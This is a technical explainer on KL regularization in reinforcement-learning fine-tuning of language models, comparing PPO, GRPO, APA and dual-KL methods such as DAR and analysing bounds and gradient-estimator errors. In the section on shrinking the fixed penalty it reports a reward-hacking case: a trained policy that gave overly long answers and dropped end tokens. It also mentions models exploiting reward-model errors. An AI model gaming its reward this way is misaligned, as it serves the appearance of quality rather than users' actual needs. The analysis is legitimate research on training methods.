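| RSPO, reverse KL | Yes | Current policy | Regularized equilibrium | Factor $1/(1+\beta\eta)$ per update, small steps |
| Proximal-point method | Yes | Solution of the previous inner game | Regularized equilibrium | Factor $1/(1+\beta\eta/2)$ per outer update, plus inner error |
| ENPO | Yes | Previous policy | Regularized equilibrium | Data needs not exponential in $1/\beta$ |
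| Offline self-play | Yes | Current policy | Regularized equilibrium | $1/n$ in the data plus $1/\sqrt{T}$ in the updates |

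## Do PPO, GRPO and dual-KL training keep a fixed target?

PPO and GRPO keep a fixed target whenever the reference penalty has a positive weight, because clipping limits each update without changing where training can stop. Many recent recipes for reasoning models set that weight to zero and keep only the limit on each update. The dual-KL objective of He and colleagues also has a fixed target, but its regularization is much weaker than the total penalty weight suggests, and their training method can weaken it further as rewards become more uniform.

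### Where PPO and GRPO apply each part

Both methods sample responses from the current policy $\pi_t$ and then take several gradient steps on that batch. Write $\rho$ for the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_t(y)$ and $A_t(y)$ for the response's advantage over the average. The trainer maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho\,A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. This is the proximal part, with $\pi_t$ as its center. The reference penalty is the fixed part, and Lambert explains that the main algorithms apply it in different places. RLOO, the third method in the table, compares each response's reward with the average for the other responses to the same prompt.

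| Method | Where the reference penalty goes | What limits each update |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Subtracted from the reward of each token | Clipping |
| RLOO | Added up over the response and subtracted from its reward | Small gradient steps |
| GRPO | A separate term in the loss | Clipping |

The placement of the penalty affects how it behaves within a batch. The example code in *Lecture 4*, a companion to Lambert's RLHF Book, computes the log-probabilities under the sampling policy and the reference model once, when the responses are sampled, and stores them. A penalty in the reward therefore stays at $\beta\log(\pi_t/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ while the policy moves. This is the tangent of the fixed penalty, so large steps can overshoot the optimum, as in ordinary mirror descent. GRPO recomputes its penalty at every gradient step. However, *Rethinking KL Regularization In RLHF* proves that PPO's placement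 is the principled one for this KL divergence and questions GRPO-type losses, so GRPO may target a somewhat different policy from $\pi_\beta$.

The weight $\beta$ may also change during training. verl, an open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning, offers both a constant $\beta$ and a controller like that of Ziegler and colleagues, which changes $\beta$ while the reference model stays fixed.

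### Why clipping is not a KL penalty

Clipping and a KL penalty toward $\pi_t$ behave differently, although both are meant to provide stability and He et al. call them equivalent ways to get it. Suppose a prompt has two responses, X and Y, each with probability 0.5 under $\pi_t$ and with advantages of 0.5 and −0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the clipped objective rises until X's probability reaches 0.6 and is flat from there to 1, so a policy that always answers X maximizes it just as well as one that answers X 60% of the time. With a KL penalty instead of clipping, the objective has exactly one maximizer.

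Clipping removes the incentive to move the policy past the edge of the band, but nothing pulls the policy back if it has already gone past, for example because of an update on another prompt.

The clipping limit also doesn't depend on the size of the advantage. With a KL penalty, a small advantage produces only a small move, so updates shrink as the policy nears the optimum. With clipping, even a tiny advantage can move the policy to the edge of the band if the trainer takes enough steps. If the optimum in the example is an even split and every update reaches that edge, the policy ends up alternating between about 44% and 56% for X. Trainers avoid this by taking only a few small steps per batch.

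The band applies to each token separately, so the probability of a whole response can still change a lot. If every token's probability rises by 20%, a 100-token response becomes about 80 million times likelier in a single round without any token leaving the band. The closed form for the two-penalty update therefore does not describe PPO, and the bound on intermediate policies that follows from it does not apply.

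Clipped training keeps the same end point. Each new batch starts with $\rho = 1$, where clipping has no effect, so the first gradient step follows the gradient of the fixed-anchor objective. Training can converge only where that gradient is zero. If the policy can represent any distribution and gives every response some probability, the only such point is $\pi_\beta$. With $\beta = 0$, by the same argument, training can converge only to a policy that puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses.

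### Fitting the fixed target directly

An early alternative to PPO removed the clipping and kept the fixed target. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, proposed a method called APA, which samples from the current policy and minimizes

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{A_t(y)}{\beta}\Big)^2.$$

The loss pulls the policy toward $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{A_t/\beta}$. If we treat a whole response as one action, $A_t$ is the reward minus a constant for the prompt, so the target is the fixed-anchor optimum at every update. The current policy supplies the samples and the average reward, but the loss does not penalize distance from it.

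The loss omits the normalizing constant $Z$, in effect setting it to 1. This would be a serious error in general, but it is harmless when the samples come from the policy being trained. Adding the same constant to every response's error then leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because probabilities sum to one. APA's first gradient step on each batch therefore has the same direction as the gradient of the fixed-anchor objective, and the method has the same stationary point. However, Zhu and colleagues apply the loss to individual tokens, with advantages that count later rewards but not later KL penalties, which shifts the stationary point somewhat.

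They compared APA with PPO and with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which trains on sampled responses with weights of $e^{A_t/\beta}$. AWR's exact update is $\pi_t\,e^{A_t/\beta}$ after normalization, so its updates are chained. They point out that AWR may fail to converge because its center changes with every update, and they found it unstable with fresh samples but better with data from one fixed policy. With the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model, APA scored higher than PPO for the same number of samples. Its final KL divergence from the original model was comparable to PPO's, and its performance was less prone to sudden drops. The reward model used for training also scored the responses, so these results show better optimization of that reward but not necessarily better answers.

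*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley et al., 2025) later estimated the missing constant, $\beta\log Z$, by sampling from the reference model. This constant is the best achievable value of the fixed-anchor objective. The method then fits the policy by least squares with one response per prompt. On mathematical reasoning, it performed competitively with PPO and GRPO and cut training time by up to half.

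### Which recipes keep the fixed part?

Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common as developers have moved from human preferences to rewards that a program can verify, and that many adaptations of RLHF code for reasoning turn them off entirely. The GLM-5, Kimi and TMax recipes fit this pattern. Lambert and colleagues cite DAPO, an open-source training system from 2025, as another that works without the reference penalty when rewards are verifiable, and they conclude that whether to use the penalty depends on the task. The penalty remains standard for training on preferences. According to the *TRL documentation*, the PPO trainer in Hugging Face's widely used training library includes a reward term that is essentially $\beta$ times the measured KL divergence. Some recent work on reasoning also keeps the penalty, including the method of Brantley and colleagues.

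Under exact training, a fixed penalty matters less when rewards are verifiable. Suppose a response earns 1 if it passes a check and 0 otherwise, and the reference model passes with probability $p$. Chained updates multiply the probabilities of all passing responses by the same factor, so in the limit the policy is the reference model restricted to passing responses, and none of them becomes more than $1/p$ times as likely. If the reference model passes 10% of the time, the largest factor is 10 and the KL divergence is 2.3 nats. A fixed penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ would only reduce the factor to 9.996.

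The fixed penalty matters more when success is rare. At a pass rate $p$ of one in a million, chained updates can multiply a passing response's probability by one million, compared with about 21,500 under a fixed penalty with $\beta = 0.1$. But a trainer who samples a few dozen responses per problem will almost never see a success at that rate, and so can learn little from the problem anyway. This supports dropping the penalty for such tasks, but doing so also lets the probability of a harmful response that passes the check grow by a factor of $1/p$. Real updates also don't preserve the relative probabilities of passing responses as exact ones do.

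Developers who drop the penalty can still monitor the KL divergence. In his lecture on regularization, Lambert says that practitioners watch it during training because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. The lecture includes logs from a GRPO run on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, with about a million sampled responses. Monitoring lets a developer stop training when the model moves too far from the reference model, but it doesn't define a point for training to converge to.

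### The dual-KL objective

PPO mixes a penalty and a clipping rule, so it has no single setting for the balance between its two parts. He and colleagues replace the mixture with two KL penalties:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[A_t(y)] - B\Big(a\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + (1-a)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_t)\Big).$$

Here $B$ is the total weight and $a$ is the share on the original model (their $\beta$ and $\alpha$). In the notation used so far, $\beta = aB$, $1/\eta = (1-a)B$ and $\lambda = 1-a$. As before, the two penalties equal one penalty of weight $B$ toward the geometric mixture $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,a}\,\pi_t^{\,1-a}$, and repeated exact updates converge to the fixed-anchor optimum for $\beta = aB$.

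The total weight alone therefore doesn't determine where training ends. With $B = 0.05$ and $a = 0.1$, the first exact update multiplies each reference probability by $e^{20r}$, before rescaling. Training with a single penalty of weight 0.05 would end there. With the dual objective, training continues until the factor is $e^{200r}$, the same end point as with a single penalty of weight 0.005.

He and colleagues tested this objective in two modified versions of PPO and in a new method, Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR). The table gives the coefficients from their experiments. The main tasks were writing summaries, giving helpful answers and avoiding harmful ones. HelpSteer2 is a separate set of prompts for general assistance.

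| Method | Total weight $B$ | Share $a$ | Weight on the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAR, main tasks | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| DAR, HelpSteer2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Dual-PPO | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.006 |
| Dual-PPO-Clip | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| PPO, main tasks | – | – | 0.03 |
| RLOO, main tasks | – | – | 0.03 |
| GRPO, main tasks | – | – | 0.04 |

On the main tasks, DAR is eight times more permissive than GRPO by the weight that determines the end point, though it looks slightly stricter by total weight. Neither setting gives a useful bound on the density ratio, because a language model scored the answers from 1 to 10. If the scores are not rescaled, $R$ is 9 and the bound is $e^{225}$ for GRPO and $e^{1800}$ for DAR.

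### Does PPO get trapped in a shrinking overlap?

He et al. argue that PPO is too restrictive because it keeps the reference penalty and clipping separate. In their account, the penalty keeps the policy in a region around $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and clipping keeps it in a region around $\pi_t$. As $\pi_t$ moves away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the overlap of the two regions shrinks and excludes policies with high rewards. They say this shrinking overlap explains why Dual-PPO's advantage over PPO grows at larger KL divergences.

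The reference penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the reference but doesn't prohibit it, so the argument is wrong to treat the penalty as a hard limit. In the argument's own formal version of PPO, the policy maximizes the fixed-anchor objective subject to one hard limit, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \Vert \pi) < \epsilon$, and that limit moves with the policy.

With exact updates, we can also show that a hard limit of this kind never traps the policy. Consider the mixture $e^{-\epsilon}\pi_t + (1-e^{-\epsilon})\pi_\beta$, which gives each response at least $e^{-\epsilon}$ times its probability under $\pi_t$. Its distance from $\pi_t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon$. The fixed-anchor objective is concave, so the mixture closes at least a fraction $1-e^{-\epsilon}$ of the gap to the maximum, and the best permitted update does at least as well:

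$$J(\pi_\beta) - J(\pi_{t+1}) \le e^{-\epsilon}\big[J(\pi_\beta) - J(\pi_t)\big].$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the gap halves within seven updates, however far $\pi_t$ is from the reference model.

A hard limit on KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ would not leave the policy stuck either. The set of policies within the limit is convex, so the straight path from the current policy to the best policy in the set stays inside it, and small steps can follow that path. Near the limit, fewer of the policies within reach of a small step satisfy it, but training still reaches the highest reward possible within the limit.

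The overlap account may be right that, in neural networks, updates toward higher reward and updates toward the reference model can interfere with each other. But dual-KL training combines the same two updates, so it would need some other advantage to avoid the problem. Since no method can beat the exact reward-KL frontier, dual-KL training that appears to do better than PPO or GRPO must optimize more effectively, use a weaker penalty, or measure KL divergence differently, and the experiments contain evidence of all three.

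### What Dual-PPO changes

The two dual versions of PPO use different coefficients, and only one also uses clipping. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model that supplied the rewards during training later scored 1,000 answers on the helpfulness task.

| Method | Average reward | Wins against the original model (%) | Wins against PPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.07 | 80.9 | – |
| Dual-PPO | 9.52 | 88.4 | 58.5 |
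| Dual-PPO-Clip | 9.58 | 90.4 | 60.4 |

Several settings changed along with the objective. The weight on the original model fell from 0.03 to 0.006 or 0.009. Both values are below 0.01, the smallest that He and colleagues tried for PPO. PPO made four passes over each batch at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, while the dual versions made one pass at three times that rate. The more successful dual version, whose proximal KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001, was close to ordinary PPO with a weaker reference penalty, fewer passes and a higher learning rate. We can therefore learn little from it about the value of a second KL penalty.

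It is also unclear whether that second penalty had any effect. He and colleagues adapted the PPO trainer from TRL and put both penalties into the reward, so the second one subtracts $(1-a)B\log(\pi/\pi_t)$. A trainer usually computes the reward right after sampling, when the policy in training is still $\pi_t$. The log-ratio is then zero for every token, and the stored value stays zero in later gradient steps. If their trainer works this way, Dual-PPO without clipping has no explicit proximal part.

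Another of their experiments suggests otherwise. They reversed the proximal KL divergence, so the reward contained $(\pi_t/\pi)\log(\pi_t/\pi)$. That term is also zero when $\pi = \pi_t$, so if the trainer computed rewards in the usual order, the two versions would be the same algorithm. Yet across three random seeds, the reversed version learned more steadily and ended with lower rewards. Either the trainer recomputed the term after the policy had moved, or the difference was due to chance. Dual-PPO's results varied a lot between seeds, so chance is possible, but the consistent difference makes it more likely that the term was sometimes nonzero.

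### Where DAR's advantage comes from

DAR fits the policy to the closed-form solution of the dual-KL objective. The trainer samples four responses per prompt from $\pi_t$ and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to the weight

$$w(y) = \Big(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\Big)^{a}\,e^{A_t(y)/B}.$$

This is AWR with an extra factor that gives less weight to responses the policy already produces more often than the reference model does. It resembles supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers, with better answers weighted more heavily.

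The earlier paper *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with separate coefficients for the two penalties. It also includes results for fine-tuning on the best of four responses with no reference penalty, a useful comparison that is missing from the later paper's results on the main tasks. The table shows win rates against the original model, judged by GPT-4 Turbo. The last row comes from the earlier paper, and the others from the later one.

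| Method | Summaries (%) | Helpful (%) | Harmless (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.87 | 80.61 | 82.94 | 78.80 |
| RLOO | 77.59 | 87.98 | 85.00 | 83.52 |
| GRPO | 83.03 | 86.93 | 85.50 | 85.15 |
| DAR | 98.27 | 93.16 | 85.84 | 92.42 |
| Fine-tuning on the best of four | 98.07 | 88.26 | 84.37 | 90.23 |

DAR's lead over GRPO averages 7.3 points, but it is 15.2 points for summaries and only 0.3 for harmless answers, which is within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on the best of four responses achieves about 70% of the average lead without either KL penalty. This comparison uses results from two papers whose RLOO scores for summaries differ by 2.6 points, a small gap next to DAR's 15.2-point lead on that task. Most of DAR's advantage there seems to come from supervised training on good samples.

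He et al. provide further evidence for this with an experiment called DAO, which uses the dual-KL objective with DAR's coefficients but optimizes it with an ordinary policy gradient and no cap on the weights. Training became unstable and the reward collapsed. They reasonably conclude that the regression form is crucial to DAR's success, which also means that the objective alone does not explain the gains.

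Length may explain some of the result for summaries, because judges of this kind often favor longer text. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, DAR's summaries averaged 250 characters and RLOO's averaged 162. The best-of-four summaries averaged 409 characters but had nearly the same win rate as DAR's, so DAR's extra factors may have prevented some padding. On the helpfulness task, DAR's answers won more often than RLOO's despite being slightly shorter.

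A weaker penalty cannot fully explain DAR's results either. On HelpSteer2, DAR's nominal weight on the original model was 0.25, compared with 0.05 for RLOO and 0.03 for GRPO. DAR still had the highest length-controlled win rate against the original model, at 54.2%, compared with 52.3% for RLOO, 50.5% for GRPO and 49.8% for best-of-four fine-tuning. DAR's lead over RLOO was only 1.9 points, though the starting model had already been trained to follow instructions and may have had less room to improve.

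### A frontier with a different axis

He and colleagues also plot reward against KL divergence and report that DAR consistently achieves the best trade-off between the two. They measure KL divergence from the original model for GRPO and the other baselines. For DAR, they use the quantity its objective penalizes, a mix with 10% of the weight on the original model and 90% on the current policy.

This makes DAR look much closer to the original model than it is. Suppose a trained policy is 20 nats from the original model and its last update moved it by 0.1 nats. The mixed value is $0.1 \times 20 + 0.9 \times 0.1$, or 2.09 nats. An identical policy trained with GRPO would appear at 20 nats. The mixed value is even lower if we measure the divergence from the normalized geometric mixture instead of adding the two terms.

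The plot fairly represents how large each method's own penalty is at a given reward. It doesn't show which method achieves the most reward at a given distance from a model that the developer has tested. That comparison would require plotting KL divergence from the original model for every method. DAR might still do well on such a plot, because its optimization seems to be effective.

### Advantage normalization

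The effective coefficient $aB$ assumes that the reward has a constant scale. DAR divides each advantage by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the advantages in the batch, so the exponent in its weight becomes

$$\frac{A_t(y)}{\sigma B} - a\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

In the original reward units, the weight on the reference model is $a\sigma B$. If $\sigma$ falls from 1.5 to 0.5 as the answers become uniformly good, that weight falls from 0.0075 to 0.0025 even though the settings haven't changed. The target therefore moves farther from the reference model as the remaining differences in reward become small.

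Normalizing the advantages can remove the target. The policy stops changing only when the exponent is the same for every response to a prompt. Since the normalized advantages have a standard deviation of 1, the log-ratios must then have a standard deviation of $1/(aB)$. With DAR's settings for the main tasks, that is 200 nats, or about 3 nats per token for a 64-token summary. In the earlier worked example with three responses, the standard deviation of the log-ratio is at most 2.7 nats for any multiplier. Exact updates with these settings would therefore keep changing the policy until it always gave response C, as chained updates do. The same would happen with the HelpSteer2 settings, which require a standard deviation of 4 nats.

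DAR's runs covered the prompts only once or twice, so they probably stopped far short of any such limit. The length of training, the learning rate and a cap of 20 on the weights seem to have determined where they ended. At $B = 0.05$, a response only 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches the cap if the policy hasn't moved from the reference model, while responses slightly below average get almost no weight. So in practice DAR mostly separates good responses from bad ones. That would explain why best-of-four fine-tuning comes so close, and why *Direct Advantage Regression* found near-optimal results for total weights from 0.01 to 0.05.

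The reference penalty has little influence on responses that clearly beat the average. If a response is one standard deviation better than average, the discount lowers its weight below the cap only when the response has become more than $e^{170}$ times as likely as under the reference model. For an average response, a factor of $e^{30}$ cuts the weight to a twentieth.

Normalization causes this problem only in some methods. A PPO trainer subtracts the reference penalty from the reward before computing advantages, so dividing by a standard deviation rescales the reward and penalty together and leaves the target unchanged. The original GRPO divides the reward by the standard deviation within each prompt's group of responses but adds the penalty separately, so its effective $\beta$ varies from prompt to prompt. A developer using DAR could keep $\beta$ constant by setting $a = \beta/(\sigma B)$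 for each batch, as long as $a$ stays below 1.

### What happens as the fixed part shrinks

He and colleagues varied $a$ on the helpfulness task while keeping $B$ at 0.05. Lowering $a$ steadily improved performance and made the answers longer. At $a = 0$, with no weight on the original model, the answers became unnecessarily long, and 8% of them lacked the token that marks the end of a response. The researchers describe this as reward hacking.

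This is a better test of the fixed target than the comparison between DAR and GRPO, because going from $a = 0.1$ to $a = 0$ raises the proximal weight only from 0.045 to 0.05, so nearly all of the change is in the fixed part. Even a weak penalty for moving away from the original model evidently helped the policy keep ending its answers properly over a run of this length. This is consistent with the discount in DAR's weights, which accumulates over tokens and so can be large for long answers of average quality.

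*Direct Advantage Regression* reports that raising the original model's share of the total weight from 10% to 80% made answers shorter and lowered the win rate, as expected when that model's weight rises from 0.005 to 0.04. The reward model used in training also judged the comparison, so some of the lost wins may have come from exploiting its errors. The paper recommends a larger share when the original model is already close to the desired behavior, and a larger total weight when the reward model or data are unreliable. A developer worried about reward errors can strengthen only the fixed penalty by raising $a$. Raising $B$ at a constant $a$ strengthens the fixed and proximal penalties by the same proportion, so it also slows training.

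## What weakens the guarantee when updates are only approximate?

The density-ratio bound still holds under approximate updates if the error is small for every possible response. The fixed penalty makes old errors fade, so their total stays limited however long training lasts. But real training keeps errors small only on average, and only over responses the current policy produces. Some widely used code also computes the wrong gradient for the penalty.

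### How errors add up

Suppose that after each update the network's log-probability for a response $y$ misses the exact update's by $e_t(y)$, and that no miss is larger than $\varepsilon$. The recursion for the log-ratio becomes

$$\ell_{t+1}(y) = \lambda\,\ell_t(y) + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{r(y)}{\beta} + e_t(y) + c_t.$$

Each error shrinks by a factor of $\lambda$ at every later update, so the errors for one response add up to at most $\varepsilon(1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots) = \varepsilon/(1-\lambda)$. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one can shift the log-ratio by up to the same amount again. The final log-ratio is therefore off by at most

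$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\lambda} = 2\varepsilon\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\beta\eta}\Big).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $1/\eta = 0.9$, as in the worked example, this is $20\varepsilon$.

Approximate updates loosen the density-ratio bound. An error in a log-probability has the same effect as an error $(\beta + 1/\eta)$ times as large in that round's reward, and the bound already allows rewards to change between rounds. Log-probability errors of up to $\varepsilon$ raise the limit from $e^{R/\beta}$ to $e^{R/\beta + 2\varepsilon/(1-\lambda)}$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the limit grows by a factor of 2.7. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, it grows by a factor of 22,000, to 485 million. An error of 0.5 nats is easy to make, because it takes only 0.001 nats per token in a 500-token response.

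Fitting the fixed-anchor optimum directly introduces this kind of error only once, so the log-ratios are off by at most $\varepsilon$. But $\varepsilon$ would probably be much larger for that fit, because reweighting 1,000 reference samples all the way to the optimum leaves an effective sample size of about 3.

With chained updates, $\lambda$ is 1 and old errors never fade, so the bound on the total error after $t$ updates is $2t\varepsilon$. In the worked example, chaining reaches the optimum after nine updates, when the bound is $18\varepsilon$, slightly better than the $20\varepsilon$ for a long run with both penalties. After 100 chained updates, the bound is $200\varepsilon$.

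These limits assume that every error pushes in the worst direction. If the errors are independent with standard deviation $s$, their sum has a standard deviation of about $2.3s$ with both penalties and $10s$ after 100 chained updates. Repeated errors, such as those from token-level mixing or from normalizing advantages, are the main concern. Stopping each update halfway to its target, measured in log-probabilities, is also a repeated error, but it only slows training and doesn't change the end point.

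### Small average error, large worst-case error

Training minimizes an average loss, which can be small even when the largest error is large. Suppose an exact update would give some harmful response a probability of one in a billion, but the network gives it one in 10,000. The error in its log-probability is 11.5 nats, yet the KL divergence between the two policies is only about 0.0001 or 0.001 nats, depending on the direction, which is too small for a trainer to notice. If the reference model also gave that response a probability of one in a billion, the ratio of the network's probability to the reference model's is now 100,000, well above the limit of 22,000.

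A small average error still gives a weaker guarantee. Let $p$ be the reference model's rate of harm and $\delta$ the KL divergence between the exact policy and the trained one. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits how far any event's probability can differ between the two policies, so the trained policy's rate of harm is at most

$$e^{R/\beta}\,p + \sqrt{\delta/2}.$$

With $\delta = 0.0001$, the second term is 0.7% no matter how rare harm was under the reference model, so further testing of that model cannot lower it.

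### Responses the policy no longer produces

If the next ten updates were exact, they would reduce the harmful response's error from 11.5 nats to 4.0. But trainers usually estimate updates from responses sampled from $\pi_t$, and a response missing from the samples gets no direct correction.

In the worked example, response C has the highest reward, 1, but a reference probability of only 0.001. Suppose the early batches contain no C, and fitting A and B also lowers the network's probability for C to one in a million. A batch of 1,000 samples now includes C about once in 1,000 updates. Training continues on A and B and settles at probabilities of about 0.058 and 0.942, which would be optimal if C didn't exist. The objective there is 0.27, compared with 0.36 at the true optimum.

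The fixed penalty should pull C back toward $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Reward minus penalty is 1.69 for C and 0.27 for both A and B, so raising C's probability would improve the objective. But the network gets this correction only when C is sampled. A typical batch doesn't include C, and the policy fits the fixed-anchor formula exactly on every response in the batch, so training appears to have converged.

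Training can also fail to correct an increase in a response's probability if that response is rarely sampled. Suppose instead that C is harmful, earns no reward and has a reference probability of $10^{-12}$, and that the network raises it to $10^{-6}$ because its wording resembles B's. The penalty on C is then 1.38, more than the whole range of rewards, but C appears in only one batch in 1,000. If its probability reached 1%, it would appear about ten times per batch and the penalty would reduce its probability. Sampling from the current policy therefore gives some protection against harmful responses that become common, but little against those that stay rare despite becoming far more likely than the exact bound allows.

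The same problem arises in the preference game behind Nan and colleagues' exponential lower bound, where the informative responses are too rare to appear. Their remedy, ENPO, keeps comparisons from all earlier rounds in its loss, so responses that the current policy has dropped can still affect training. A practical version outperformed the baselines they tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the same amount of compute.

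### Importance weights and clipping

A trainer can estimate an average under $\pi$ using samples drawn from another distribution $q$ by multiplying each sample's contribution by the importance weight $\pi(y)/q(y)$.

Such weights alone don't restore a lost response. If $q$ is the reference model, C appears about once per batch, but its weight is $10^{-6}/10^{-3}$, or 0.001. Its average effect on an ordinary policy gradient is as small as before, although it now comes in small, regular amounts. The gradient for a response is proportional to that response's own probability, wherever the samples come from.

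The method of He and colleagues, DAR, weights responses toward the updated policy instead. With the penalties from the worked example, C's weight is 4.1 once rescaled, so an exact update would raise its probability from $10^{-6}$ to $4.1 \times 10^{-6}$. But DAR samples from $\pi_t$, so C appears in only one batch in 1,000. When it does appear, it makes up 0.1% of the samples, and a perfect fit to the weighted batch gives it a probability of 0.4%, about 1,000 times too high. The estimate is right on average but almost never close in a single batch. Drawing some of the samples from the reference model would help, because C would then appear regularly with a small weight.

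Importance weights become very noisy for long responses because a response's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If the log-weight of each token varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the effective sample size for 1,000-token responses is about 8% of the batch. For 4,000-token responses, it is about 0.005%.

Trainers often clip large weights to reduce this noise, but clipping adds bias. Suppose a trainer fits the fixed-anchor optimum directly from reference samples and caps the weights at 20. C should get a weight of 586, so the cap lowers its fitted probability from 0.586 to 0.046. This reduces reward but keeps the policy closer to the reference model. The bias is more dangerous when the trainer needs to make a response less likely. If a response has become 50 times more likely since the trainer sampled it, a cap of 20 cuts the weight on its penalty by 60%.

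### When the penalty has the wrong gradient

Even with plenty of samples, the code may not apply the intended penalty. For a sampled response $y$, $d$ denotes $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. Trainers use three estimates of the KL divergence, $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$. Their effect depends on whether the trainer subtracts the estimate from the reward as a plain number or adds it to the loss and differentiates it.

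| Estimate | Average value | Gradient when in the reward | Gradient when in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1 = d$ | Correct | Correct | Zero on average |
| $k_2 = d^2/2$ | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| $k_3 = e^{-d} - 1 + d$ | Correct | Wrong | That of the reversed KL divergence |

The table assumes that responses are sampled from the policy being trained. Changing the policy alters both the log-ratio of each response and its probability, but automatic differentiation of a sampled loss captures only the change in log-ratios. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) points out that this part averages to zero for $k_1$, so the penalty adds only noise. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same results for all three estimates in the loss. RSPO's squared log-ratio penalty is proportional to $k_2$, so its gradient is correct when the samples come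 from the current policy.

GRPO puts $k_3$ in the loss. Its average gradient is that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \Vert \pi)$, with the two models swapped. Tang and Munos give the resulting optimum when a response is a single choice:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\nu - r(y)},$$

where the constant $\nu$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In their small simulations, training with this loss converged to that policy instead of the fixed-anchor optimum, and larger samples did not remove the difference.

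This optimum has no useful density-ratio bound. Because the probabilities sum to one, $\nu$ is at most $\beta$ above the highest reward, so no response falls below $\beta/(\beta+R)$ times its reference probability. But $\nu$ can be arbitrarily close to the highest reward, so if $R$ is greater than $\beta$, there is no general limit on how much likelier a response can become. In the worked example, C has a probability of 0.89 at this optimum and 0.586 at the fixed-anchor optimum. If we lower C's reference probability to $10^{-12}$ and give the difference to B, C still gets 0.89 at this optimum, but only about one in 700 million at the fixed-anchor optimum. Training would be unlikely to reach this optimum because it would almost never sample C, but the developer would be relying on C being rarely sampled, not on the penalty.

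GRPO applies the loss one token at a time, so the formula is exact only for one-token responses. Tang and Munos show that summing correct token-level gradients still leaves out part of the gradient for a whole response, namely the effect of early tokens on the divergence at later ones. Training then does too little to discourage openings after which the policy departs most from the reference model.

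Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested $k_1$ and $k_3$ in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with the initial model as the fixed reference and $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1. Training was often unstable with $k_1$ in the loss, and it collapsed partially or completely with $k_3$ in the reward at every $\beta$ tested. It was stable with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ in the loss.

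Of those two, $k_1$ in the reward, which has the correct gradient, gave better results. At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen's accuracy was about 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions outside its training. Llama's relative gains were 16% and 4%. This is good evidence for using the correct gradient, though accuracy doesn't measure how far the policy moved from the reference model.

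$k_3$ may be stable in the loss only when it is applied to individual tokens. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) trained diffusion language models with estimates for whole sequences, and found that $k_3$ produced rare, extreme spikes that derailed training, while $k_2$ stayed steady. The spikes come from the term $e^{-d}$. Over a long sequence, $d$ can vary by many nats, and a single sample with $d = -20$ contributes about 485 million.

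### GRPO's missing importance weight

The penalty in GRPO has another error when the trainer takes several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step, the responses come from $\pi_t$ but the penalty should be an average under the new policy $\pi$. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, show that the KL term therefore needs an importance weight, which GRPO omits. Their corrected term for each token is

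$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\big[w\,k_3\big], \qquad w = \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}.$$

The correction also repairs the reversed gradient if the trainer differentiates $w$ along with $k_3$. On the first step $w$ is 1, and the gradient of $w\,k_3$ is

$$\big[(e^{-d} - 1 + d) + (1 - e^{-d})\big]\nabla\log\pi(y) = d\,\nabla\log\pi(y),$$

which is the correct gradient for one token. The weight matters even when its value is close to 1, because its derivative supplies the part that differentiating $k_3$ alone leaves out.

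The measured gains are large, but the weight may not have caused them. With Qwen3-4B and an 8,000-token context, a variant that uses the same KL direction as GRPO reached a best score of 52% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 41% for GRPO and 47% for DAPO. That variant also used a different clipping rule and DAPO's methods for selecting prompts. It periodically replaced its reference with the current policy, so these runs don't test a fixed target.

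Zhang and colleagues also clip the weights, and describe the clipping range as a trade-off between bias and variance. Correcting individual tokens isn't enough for whole responses either, because Shah and colleagues note that an unbiased penalty on a whole response needs a weight for the whole response, which is very noisy when the response is long. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) finds that even $k_2$ becomes biased when the samples come from an older policy, though usually less than $k_1$ or $k_3$.

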